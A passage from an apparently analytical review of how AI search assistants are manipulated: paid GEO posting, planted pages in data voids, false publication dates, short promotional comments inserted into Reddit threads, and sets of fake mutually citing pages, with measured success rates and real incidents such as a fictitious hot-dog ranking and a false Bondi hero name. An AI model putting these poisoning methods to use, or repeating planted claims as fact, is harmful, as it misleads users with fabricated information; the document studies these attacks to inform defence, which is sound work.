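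Counting citations also exaggerates the effect of the extra articles, because a single answer can cite several. With one article, 24 of the 50 answers presumably cited it. Even if all 50 answers cited at least one of the 20 articles, the number of affected answers would only have roughly doubled. Publishing more articles also didn't increase citations from every assistant. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles, and Google cited them only at the lowest volumes.

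### Thirteen posts for $14

Businesses already sell this kind of posting as GEO. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues found 13 sellers, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most sellers offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content. Fewer offered to place content across several publishing sites. The paper gives their number as three in its text and six in its table, all of them Chinese. The survey also lists Profound, the source of the 6.81-day figure, as offering monitoring and content. It relied on the sellers' own claims and didn't test whether the services work.

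To test a seller, the team made up a laboratory technique, "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", and confirmed that neither the ten assistants nor three major search engines had any information about it. Posing as researchers who wanted publicity for a recent publication, the team contacted the seller, who asked which assistants they wanted to reach. The team chose the cheapest option, at $14.

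The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, 28 minutes later, the seller had published 13 posts: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on the news app Yidianzixun, and one each on CSDN and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The researchers opened all 13 without logging in, then started asking assistants about PedoSAT. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts, and its answer contained the markers.

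This was exactly an hour after the seller had finished and 88 minutes after the payment. The Sohu post could have gone online at any point in the 28 minutes after the payment, so the time from its publication to the answer was at most 88 minutes.

The seller used accounts with a history of posts for unrelated businesses, and access to those accounts may be the main thing the $14 paid for. A new account couldn't have published on Toutiao, but the seller could put four posts there in under half an hour. Restricting new accounts may therefore do little against someone who rents access to an older one.

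This single purchase shows that paying for a post can put a false statement into a widely used assistant's answer within an hour and a half. It doesn't show how often this works, since a seller who succeeds with only one order in five could have produced the same result. Doubao was also among the fastest assistants in the main experiment, when the researchers did the posting themselves, so the speed may be due more to Doubao than to the seller. And because PedoSAT had no competition, the purchase doesn't show that $14 could get a new brand into an answer about the best running shoes.

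Sellers have an interest in blurring this distinction. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), describes how they demonstrate results by asking an assistant about the client before the campaign, when the brand is absent from the answer, and again afterwards, when it appears. That comparison is good evidence with an invented name and unique markers, but weak for a real brand, because the brand may have had other publicity in the meantime and an assistant can give different answers to the same question.

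### Paid posting at scale

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ordered two articles for a fictitious company and used the accounts that published them to trace a much larger network. They searched for the names of clients that those accounts promoted, looked for other accounts posting about the same clients in a coordinated way, and repeated the process. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. Most of the classification was automated, though a human checker agreed with it on 89% of 153 sampled articles.

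In October 2026 they asked nine assistants to recommend products and services in categories that the network promoted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2% if apparent copies on other sites are counted, and to 20% if every page that mentions the relevant client is counted. The 20% is an upper limit, because it includes genuine news coverage. All three figures cover only questions that the network was trying to influence, so the share across all questions is presumably much lower.

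These results support the Fudan team's finding that the choice of site matters. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had posted for the clients in these questions, but only 4 of the 391 accounts on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles. The accounts didn't need many followers, since the median account on Bilibili had nine.

A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading competitor in 68%. How often they named a client was unrelated to how many articles the network had published for it in the previous year. This is consistent with the Sohu test, because a client can get more links without getting more recommendations. Some clients also had genuine coverage, so Tang and colleagues can't say how many of the recommendations the network caused. They didn't measure the time from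 publication to answer, and they couldn't test Doubao, which blocks access from outside mainland China.

Some of the rates from spring 2026 may already be out of date. The Fudan team reported its findings to all ten AI companies, and six said they would take them into account. China's internet regulator also began a campaign against AI misuse in April, the month of the posting tests. The campaign's targets included "data poisoning", and DeepSeek added anomaly detection to its data collection, according to the regulator's own account of the first phase, 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Wenxin) had tightened their review of training data and output by September.

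Even so, the trade seems to have survived. In March, before the campaign, a national television programme had exposed a service that got assistants to recommend a fictitious product. 北京青年报 found in June that sellers were still in business and had switched to blander descriptions such as "source management". Tang and colleagues found that the number of accounts posting each month did not fall after the broadcast, although the network used fewer headlines promising a top-ten ranking. When they queried Wenxin in October, 18% of the pages it cited came from accounts in the network.

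## Field experiment: pages planted on topics with no other sources

The Fudan team put most of its posts on platforms that assistants already cited. An attacker like the Ulvexa seller may have only their own website, so Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how often a single page on such a site appears in assistants' answers. In a study that cost $1,080, they invented 56 topics and published one page about each. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%.

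### Five ways to create a data void

The topics follow five strategies from the 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, in which Golebiewski and boyd expanded the three types of void in their 2018 version:

- **Breaking news.** The researchers attached invented claims to real but harmless events. One page explained why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red.
- **Strategic new terms.** The study's coined phrases included "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and automated decision systems are switched off.
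- **Outdated terms.** "Heart balm actions" were once lawsuits over emotional harm. The planted page redefined them as emotional-security claims for pregnant women.
- **Fragmented concepts.** One page gave two-factor authentication the unfamiliar name "dual proof login shielding".
- **Problematic queries.** One page affirmed a conspiracy theory that governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas, and the matching question took this for granted.

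Two of the researchers drafted 90 ideas, and their colleagues rejected those that already had coverage or might harm readers. ChatGPT wrote pages of 700 to 1,000 words, each with several markers. The aircraft page, for example, cited a nonexistent "AeroColor Safety Study 2025".

Every question contained the attacker's term or claim, so the 31% applies to people whom the attacker has already persuaded to ask about it. The figure also may not hold for dangerous claims, because the researchers chose harmless ones and assistants may be more careful about something like an invented medicine.

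The researchers counted a response as a success if it cited the page, used its content without a link, or only listed it as a source. Answers that cited the page in order to doubt it also counted. If only answers that cite or use the page without any warning are counted, the rate falls to 109 of 504, or 22%.

### An established site, a new site and an undiscovered one

The researchers varied how easily search engines could find and trust the pages. They put 20 pages on a domain that was more than six years old and had links from other sites ("high visibility"). They put another 21 on new sites on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and submitted these to Google by hand ("medium"). The remaining 15 went on new GitHub Pages sites that search engines had to find unaided ("low").

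| Assistant | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 47 of 60 (78%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 0 of 45 |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27 of 63 (43%) | 0 of 45 |
| Sonar Pro | 31 of 60 (52%) | 19 of 63 (30%) | 0 of 45 |
| All three | 101 of 180 (56%) | 55 of 189 (29%) | 0 of 135 |

No assistant showed a low-visibility page in any of the 135 responses. Without those pages, the overall success rate rises to 42.3%. The 135 responses cover only 15 pages, so the absence of successes is less conclusive than it looks. If 18% of such pages could succeed, a sample of 15 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. The low-visibility pages may also have failed because no search engine had found them, in which case the experiment didn't test how assistants treat obscure pages they can retrieve.

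Guerra and colleagues report most of their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 75% chance has odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. An odds ratio of 3.57 would raise a 30% chance to about 60%, not to 107%, because it multiplies the odds rather than the probability.

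The study compares each visibility level with the average of all three, after adjusting for the other factors. The odds ratios are 17.5 for high visibility, 3.43 for medium and 0.02 for low. The 17.5 is hard to interpret because the low-visibility pages, which never succeeded, lower the average. Comparing high with medium visibility is more useful. The odds of success for a page on the established site were about five times (17.5/3.43) those for a page on a new site that the researchers had submitted to Google.

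That advantage was very large for Gemini and moderate for Sonar Pro, but ChatGPT showed pages from the free new sites slightly more often than pages from the established one. The two groups of pages covered different topics, which may explain the small difference for ChatGPT. Still, an attacker who wants to reach ChatGPT users may not need an established site.

The study found no significant difference between the assistants overall, because Gemini's high rate of showing pages from the established site and its low rate for the new sites nearly cancel out. Gemini was twice as likely as ChatGPT to show a page on the established site. A user therefore can't choose the safer assistant without knowing what kind of site the attacker has.

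Gemini, which searches with Google, rarely showed the medium-visibility pages even though Google had indexed them, so being indexed was evidently not enough. The established site differed from the new sites in age, links and host, so the experiment can't identify which difference mattered. All 20 high-visibility pages were on that one domain, so some of the effect may be specific to that site.

### Optimizing the page made no detectable difference

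The researchers gave 46 of the pages five features they had found to be associated with retrieval or citation on existing websites: technical terms, statistics, links to outside sources, an early summary and a section on safety or limitations. They removed these features from the other ten pages. The pages with the features did no better, with an odds ratio of 0.91 compared with the average of the two groups, a difference well within the range of chance.

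The study could rule out a doubling of the odds relative to that average, but not a smaller benefit. The most likely reason for the null result is that a page about algorithmic sanctuary zones has almost no competing pages. For this kind of attack, a seller of GEO services who can get text onto a trusted site is probably more useful to an attacker than one who improves the text.

### Sceptical questions and warnings

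Asking a sceptical question did little to protect the user from seeing the planted page. The attack succeeded for 28% of sceptical questions, 31% of neutral ones and 34% of excited ones. The odds ratio for a sceptical tone was 0.77, and the difference could be due to chance.

Sceptical questions had a clearer effect on warnings. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 40 (27%) contained a warning. The standard was generous, because any expression of doubt near the citation counted, such as a remark that the source wasn't official. Combining the three assistants gives these figures for each tone:

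| Tone of question | Cited or used the page | With a warning | Without a warning, as a share of all 168 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 8 (16%) | 25% |
| Excited | 55 | 14 (25%) | 24% |
| Sceptical | 44 | 18 (41%) | 15% |

Sceptical users were noticeably less likely than neutral ones to receive the planted material without a warning. Guerra and colleagues call this protection weak, which is reasonable because the assistants still passed on the material without a warning in about one in seven responses to sceptical users. Gemini was the least cautious. When it answered neutral questions with planted content, it included a warning in only one of 18 answers. ChatGPT warned in seven of 13 answers to sceptical questions.

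The researchers also tried two other versions of the neutral questions, in 336 further responses. In one, they told the assistant that the topic was emerging and that it should prioritize newer discussions. Successes rose from 52 to 57 out of 168, which could easily be chance, and did not change for ChatGPT. In the other, they added two more phrases from the planted page to the question, and successes rose from 52 to 65. An attacker may gain more by teaching people the page's vocabulary than by getting them to ask for recent material.

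### Day 2, day 10 and day 25

Google indexed the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours, but the researchers didn't start questioning the assistants until AI companies' crawlers had arrived, ten days after launch. They could observe those visits only on the established site, because GitHub hosted the other sites. They repeated the questions daily and took their results from day 25, when the answers had become fairly stable.

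The study therefore shows how many pages had reached the answers by day 25, but not how quickly. A page that appeared on day 25 might have been available to the assistant on day 3, but nobody asked about it then. The crawler visits don't establish a ten-day minimum either, since an assistant can also get a page through an outside search engine. The $14 purchase in the Fudan study reached an answer in under 90 minutes.

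None of the low-visibility pages had reached the AI answers by day 25, but they might have done so later if a search engine had found them.

The answers were still changing on day 25. Depending on the assistant, 14% to 18% of topics changed status between the last two daily runs, for example from cited to absent. Over the last five days, 23% to 34% did. Two people who ask the same question a day apart may therefore get different answers, and a defender who checks once may miss a planted page.

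### Does recency explain the success of breaking news?

Breaking news was the most successful strategy. Its odds ratio was 3.57 compared with the average of all five, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 8.2. The study's results for individual topics add up as follows:

| Strategy | Topics | Successful responses | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
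| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

The percentages somewhat overstate the lead of breaking news, because that strategy had fewer low-visibility pages than the others. The odds ratios adjust for this. Only the results for breaking news and problematic queries differ clearly from the average.

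Guerra and colleagues suggest that breaking-news pages may benefit from recency and from their link to a real event, but leave the question open. The pages' actual age can't explain their advantage, because the researchers launched all 56 pages together and collected all the answers on the same day.

A displayed date is a more plausible cause, because only the breaking-news pages had to show one. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to passages, and all seven language models they tested moved newer-looking passages up the ranking. But those models were ranking 100 passages per query, while a planted page in a data void has few competitors. The breaking-news pages also named an author and a location, so the field experiment can't isolate the effect of the date. When Guerra and colleagues analysed existing web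 pages, those that clearly showed their origin, such as the author and date, had slightly lower odds of retrieval.

The event could also make the search engine favour new pages. Google says its freshness systems do this when searchers would expect recent material, as with a search for "earthquake" just after one happens. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* reports newer citations for time-sensitive questions, which fits this pattern. New pages might therefore get a boost for a question about the airshow but not for one about heart balm actions, though genuine reports about the airshow would get the same boost.

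The outdated terms provide a partial test of whether freshness helped. Golebiewski and boyd argue that this strategy works because search engines depend on freshness, which lets a new page displace old ones. If freshness were a powerful advantage in this experiment, the outdated terms should have done well too, but they did no better than the coined terms, which had no older pages to displace. The instruction to look for newer discussions also had little effect, although the study doesn't break that result down by strategy.

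Recency can't explain the large differences among the breaking-news pages either. Among those with medium visibility, a page about an invented startup and Singapore's 2026 budget succeeded in eight of nine responses, while a page about a fungus-based plastic and a renewable-energy assembly succeeded in one.

The wording of the questions may matter more. "Singapore Airshow 2026" names an event that probably took place after the models' training ended, so the assistant has to search, and hardly any page except the planted one mentions both the airshow and a rule about red aircraft. But an assistant asked about "negotiated guilt resolution", one of the study's fragmented concepts, can recognise this as plea bargaining and use the many reliable pages about it.

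Search engines may also handle some of the other strategies better. The 2019 edition of *Data Voids*, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), says that search engines can fix problematic queries and forgotten terms much more easily than new terms or breaking news. The results roughly follow that order. The 3.57 figure compares breaking news with the average of all five strategies, so part of it reflects the failure of the conspiracy pages.

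Recency is therefore probably not the main explanation, though a preference for new pages on current events may contribute. Researchers could test this by publishing matching pages about recent and older events, randomly assigning the displayed dates, and asking equally specific questions about each.

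## Laboratory tests of newer dates and inserted text

In a laboratory test, researchers can show a model the same pages twice with one detail changed, such as a date. If the output changes consistently, that detail was probably the cause. Field experiments can rarely isolate a cause, because real pages with different dates usually also differ in topic, wording and host. Laboratory tests suggest that older models promote passages that look recent, and show that some 2026 models recommend a product after reading a few planted pages. But most of these tests start with the planted text already in the search results, so they leave out the step of getting it there, which can take days.

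### The same passage with a newer date

Fang and colleagues used two public collections of search questions, from 2021 and 2022, for which human assessors had already judged the relevance of many passages. For each of 129 questions, they took four steps:

1. They retrieved 100 passages with BM25, a standard method that matches words.
2. They had a language model sort the passages by relevance, working through the list in groups of ten.
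3. They added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The top passage got 1 January 1926, the next one 1927, and so on down to 2025 for the last.
4. They had the same model sort the dated passages again.

The dates were therefore in the opposite order to the model's own ranking. The list would stay roughly the same if the model ignored dates and would reverse if it ranked by date alone.

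In the table, the two figures in a cell are for the 2021 and 2022 collections.

| Model | Top ten became newer by (years) | Average move per passage (ranks) | Pairwise choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 2.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 / 2.8 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 12.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 / 2.2 | 2.6 / 2.4 | 21.0% |
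| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 / 3.0 | 3.6 / 3.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 / 4.8 | 5.0 / 5.3 | 25.2% |

Neighbouring passages were one year apart, so the shift in years is a shift in rank. The largest shift, 4.8 years, is what would result if the passage at rank 58 replaced the one at rank 10 and the rest of the top ten stayed the same. The furthest any single passage moved was 95 places.

The last column comes from a simpler test. The researchers showed a model two passages that the assessors had rated equally relevant and asked which was more relevant. They then added a date of 1980 to the passage it chose and 2025 to the other, and asked again. The model switched to the other passage in 9% to 25% of cases.

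Some of these changes may have nothing to do with dates. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered the top ten made it newer, even if the model was only inconsistent. In the pairwise test, the model's first choice always got the old date, so any reversal counted as a preference for new passages. Fang and colleagues don't report a control run without dates, which would have shown how much the rankings vary anyway. The pairwise test also used a 45-year gap, which is far larger than the gap between this week's page and last year's.

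The preference for recent dates is probably real, because other studies have found it too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues in which recent dates had an effect, and cautions that a recent date helps with time-sensitive questions but not necessarily with stable definitions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI models comparing pairs of answers favoured the one labelled as recent, but their written explanations rarely mentioned the date. Asking an assistant why it chose a source may therefore not reveal the preference.

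### A false date at the cut-off

Even a small change in rank can decide whether the model reads a page. Suppose a supplement seller has an old post claiming that vitamin D cures insomnia. An assistant retrieves five passages on the subject, but its language model reads only the top three. Suppose also that the reranker behaves as if it gave each passage a relevance score out of 100 and took off two points for each year of age. With invented numbers, the scores in 2026 might be:

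| Passage | Relevance | Date shown | Score | Score if the seller changes the date to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital page | 90 | 2021 | 80 | 80 |
| Health agency page | 86 | 2022 | 78 | 78 |
| Review of clinical trials | 84 | 2018 | 68 | 68 |
| Seller's post | 76 | 2019 | 62 | 76 |
| Forum thread | 62 | 2023 | 56 | 56 |

The false date moves the seller's post up only one place, but the model now reads it instead of the review of clinical trials. A post that the seller actually published this week would get the same 76 points. An attacker can therefore benefit from the freshness preference either by publishing a new page or by putting a false date on an old one.

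The result also depends on the competing passages. In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) trained a small model to rewrite product snippets (the short summaries in search results) so that another model would select them. The training failed when the small model's input included only the snippet it was rewriting, but worked when the input also included the competing snippets.

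### Date tests on 2026 models

Fang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested newer models but used a different kind of date, the day a system collected its copy of a page. They gave each model an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision time, and asked about a fact on a date when the newer version was already current. For example, they asked which team an ice hockey player was on in July 2025, after a transfer. They labelled one version as collected on the date in the question and the other as collected a day later, then swapped the labels.

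When the older version had the matching collection date, the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. Swapping the dates should make no difference, since collecting an old page later doesn't update it. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped.

The two strongest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were much less affected. They lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points, which could be chance. Both always reason before answering, which may partly explain their smaller losses. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3.5 cut its loss from 30 points to 11, but another reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 52.

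The results suggest that the large effects in older models may not carry over to the best current ones, though cheaper models may still be vulnerable. The test doesn't settle whether current models are misled by a false publication date, because the models favoured a date that matched the question, not the newest date, and an attacker usually can't control when a system collects a page.

Some of the preference for new pages may also come from the search engine. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, models with web search did substantially better on recent law than older law. The other comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. This would fit the finding in *What Drives AI Citations?* that ChatGPT and Gemini cite older pages less, although that comparison can't separate the search engine's preference from the model's.

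### Thirteen words on a Reddit page

An attacker can add a comment to an old page instead of publishing a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on deep-research agents, assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They asked three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an Xfinity internet contract. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and searched Google through a commercial service.

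User-generated sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of those user-generated pages. The study therefore provides good evidence about Reddit. Its evidence about Wikipedia is weak, although Wikipedia is prominent in the paper's argument, because the researchers counted it together with Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora, and the whole group made up at most 1.6% of any agent's retrieved pages.

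For at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more differently worded questions. An attacker can therefore search for a topic, note which Reddit thread keeps appearing and add a comment there, rather than wait for a new page to be discovered.

The researchers also ran the questions through two commercial agents. They could see the agents' citations but could not alter their search results. User-generated sites made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages without citing them.

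In the attack test, the searches and the pages were real, but the inserted text was not online. The researchers chose the user-generated page that came up most often for each topic. Whenever a live search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to the end of its snippet before the agent read it. One such text promoted CancelEase, a service that doesn't exist: "Many customers use CancelEase to simplify canceling Xfinity internet without hassle or fees."

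| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the product | Report named it when the page came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The third column gives the success rate over all questions, and the last column shows how persuasive the text was once an agent had it. When the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one, the overall success rates rose to between 33% and 46%.

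The simulation assumes that the search engine would choose the attacker's words for the snippet, but a search engine would often leave out a real comment at the end of a long thread. The original snippets also had only about 25 words, so the added text made up about a third of what the agent saw of the page. The researchers therefore also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. The agents then named the product in 18% to 31% of all reports. That is less than with snippets, but still a lot for text that made up under 4% of what the agents retrieved.

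In a separate test on the Xfinity topic, Co-STORM named the product in 15% of reports when it received an eight-word text, 72% with 13 words and 100% with 21 words, so 13 words is not a threshold. But in the main experiment, with about 13 words on the same topic, it named the product in 41% of reports. The results evidently vary a lot with the run or the exact wording, so small differences between the results for different lengths mean little.

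The experiment also left out moderation, which a comment posted on Reddit would have to get past. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang said that planted text is hard to distinguish from an ordinary user's, and that moderators can't reasonably ban people from recommending a restaurant. Reddit replied that it has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years. The researchers didn't measure how long such comments stay up or how soon Google would index them.

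### From a mention to a recommendation

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counted answers that recommended an attacker's product or service, but not answers that only named it. The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, consumer technology and legal services. Each model answered every question seven times, once with clean search results and once with each of six kinds of manipulation, or 308 cases per model. The clean results were stored copies of real Google results. In the manipulated versions, planted pages replaced the first result or the first three. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each final answer made such a recommendation.

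The success rate averaged 13.4% and depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of the manipulated cases. The rate was 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. The kind of manipulation mattered just as much:

| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
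| Hidden instructions to the AI | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet on a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that imitates an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An imitation authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Prompt injection almost always failed, while false evidence often worked. The first two rows used the same hiding places in the page, so the difference in their results comes from the text. Hidden instructions mostly had no effect on the models, but hidden claims sometimes changed Gemini 3 Flash's answers.

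The researchers varied the number of apparent sources only on Gemini 3 Flash. The model recommended the product in 39% of cases when one page supported it, 55% when two different pages did, and 77% when three did. Repeating a single page did not have this effect. Placing three planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the ten results made little difference. For this model, getting several pages into the results should therefore help an attacker more than ranking first.

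The success rate doesn't capture all of an attack's influence. After the attack with an imitation authority and two citing pages, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still moved clearly towards the attacker's claim. After the hidden-text attacks, the share was under 3%, which may be little more than normal variation between answers.

GPT-5.4-mini's low rate did not extend to newer subjects. In another test, the researchers planted three pages recommending a fabricated "skill", an add-on that gives an AI agent a new ability. GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but in eight of ten cases with clean search results, it wrongly denied that the agent software OpenClaw, or a way to add skills to it, existed.

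GPT-5.4-mini searched relatively little in the main test, and Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely on their training data. This would protect them on established topics such as health or finance, but much less on products that appeared after their training, where data voids are common.

### Whether the page gets that far

These tests can show that a date or a planted sentence changes a model's output, but they can't measure how often a new page would reach the model, because the researchers supplied the passages, altered pages that a search had already found, or placed their own pages at the top of the results.

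Tests that leave out the search step can give the wrong answer even about the effects of wording. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that a change meant to appeal to the language model may make a page lose its place in the search results. Their test system searches 171,003 web pages for passages with matching words, reranks those passages and gives the top ten to GPT-5-mini. For each question, they chose a page that had reached the top ten, rewrote it with one of ten GEO techniques, put the new version in the index and ran the search again.

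On average, rewriting the main text reduced the share of these pages in the top 20 at retrieval from 58% to 53%. After reranking, 16% had dropped out of the top ten, and the share that GPT-5-mini cited fell from 50% to 47%. These declines occurred partly because some techniques replaced everyday words with rarer ones that searchers don't use. Across the experiments, 5.8% of the pages fell from rank 10 to rank 11, just outside the set that the model reads.

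Part of this loss comes from the test's design, because every page started in the top ten and almost any change could only push some of them out. The average relative loss in the top 20 also depended on the retrieval method. It was 9% with a method that compares words and 2% with one that compares meanings. However, rewriting titles, descriptions and headings instead of the main text raised the share of pages in the top 20 to 71% and the share cited to 52%. A test that gave GPT-5-mini a fixed set of pages would have missed the gain at retrieval.

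SAGEO Arena adds each rewritten page to its index immediately, so it can't measure the wait for a crawler either. For a page that arrives through an index, the chance that a planted claim appears in an answer is a product:

*chance that the index contains the claim × chance that the search returns it × chance that the answer repeats it*

Zhang and colleagues measured the last two factors in an additional test with 460 questions about supplements. The altered pages came up for 21.5% of them, and the agent named the invented compound in 46.5% of those cases, or 10% overall. The agent was about as easy to persuade as in the main experiment, but it found the altered pages far less often.

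The 10% rate assumes that every such comment has been indexed. If only a fifth had been indexed after three days, the rate would be 2%. Minutes after posting, the rate would usually be zero, however persuasive the text, because the comments would not have been indexed yet.

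## Incident reports: blogs, forums and newly registered sites

In a real incident, an assistant has to find a page that somebody has put on the public web, a step most laboratory tests leave out. Three false stories from 2025 and 2026 have dates precise enough to put limits on how long this took. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, ranked himself first among hot-dog-eating reporters. An unknown person published a false name for the man who disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Members of a Reddit group joked that rabies had killed the US president and vice president.

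| | Hot-dog ranking | "Edward Crabtree" | Rabies deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went online | February 2026 | 14 December 2025, by 9.46 pm | 7 June 2026 |
| First known AI repetition | Within 24 hours | 15 December, 12.25 am | By 25 June |
| Repeated by | Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, ChatGPT | Grok | DuckDuckGo's Search Assist |
| Not repeated by | Claude | None reported | Some unnamed chatbots |
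| Correction | Answers changed after press coverage | Grok withdrew the name within hours, then gave it again at about 4 am | DuckDuckGo fixed the answer |

### A hot-dog contest that never happened

Germain had heard from Lily Ray, a search-optimization expert, that companies were changing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He tested this with a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which took him 20 minutes to write, according to his BBC article as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). The page ranked Germain first in a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part.

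In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google repeated the page almost word for word in both the Gemini app and AI Overviews. Claude didn't repeat the claim, but Gizmodo points out that it may have been more discerning or may just not have picked up the page yet.

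Germain's personal site gets little traffic, but it wasn't new, and search engines may already have been crawling it. That could explain why its content reached AI answers so much faster than content on Yesilyurt's new domain, which took up to ten days to reach ChatGPT. Germain's subject was also a nearly perfect data void. Gizmodo found that search interest in it was a flat line, so the page had no competition, but hardly anyone would have seen the answer either.

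After the BBC article came out, Gizmodo asked Google and ChatGPT the same kind of question. Google's AI Overview now found "no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". When Gizmodo pressed further, it described a misinformation case involving a journalist, without naming Germain or linking to his page. ChatGPT first made up a hypothetical podium of well-known technology reporters. After further questions, it named Germain, dismissed the ranking as a misleading or humorous single-source item, and linked to the original page and the coverage.

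Gizmodo took the new answers as a sign that the companies had intervened. They may have, but an assistant that searched for the subject could now also find articles explaining the hoax, and could have given a better answer without any change to its software.

A second invented page makes a general fix look unlikely. Germain had also written about the best hula-hooping traffic police officers, all of them fictitious. During the Scientific American interview, after the BBC article, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI Overview described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops and an officer in Miami who kept three spinning.

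Germain says that businesses use the same method on subjects that matter more. Gizmodo lists some of his examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that AI answers falsely described as free from side effects. Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies they ranked highly. These examples are closer to the Ulvexa case than the hot-dog example is. But Gizmodo gives no publication dates for the promotional pages, so the examples don't show how quickly the method works.

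### A false name within hours

The attack at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025 killed 15 people. Ahmed al-Ahmed, a Syrian-born bystander, tackled and disarmed one of the gunmen. That evening, an article on a website called The Daily instead credited "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional.

Reuters found from public records that someone had registered the site's domain on the day of the attack, according to Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting*. The address resembled that of a real news outlet, The Daily Aus, which says in *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation* that several of its readers had written to warn it about the copy.

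The most detailed timeline comes from the Australian news site Crikey, in an article that also appeared as Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025). Someone had posted the story on X by 9.46 pm, less than three hours after the attack began. Grok is first known to have repeated it at 12.25 am. The story can't be older than the attack it describes, so Grok repeated it between 2 hours 39 minutes and about 5 hours 40 minutes after publication. If Grok gave an earlier reply that nobody recorded, the time was shorter.

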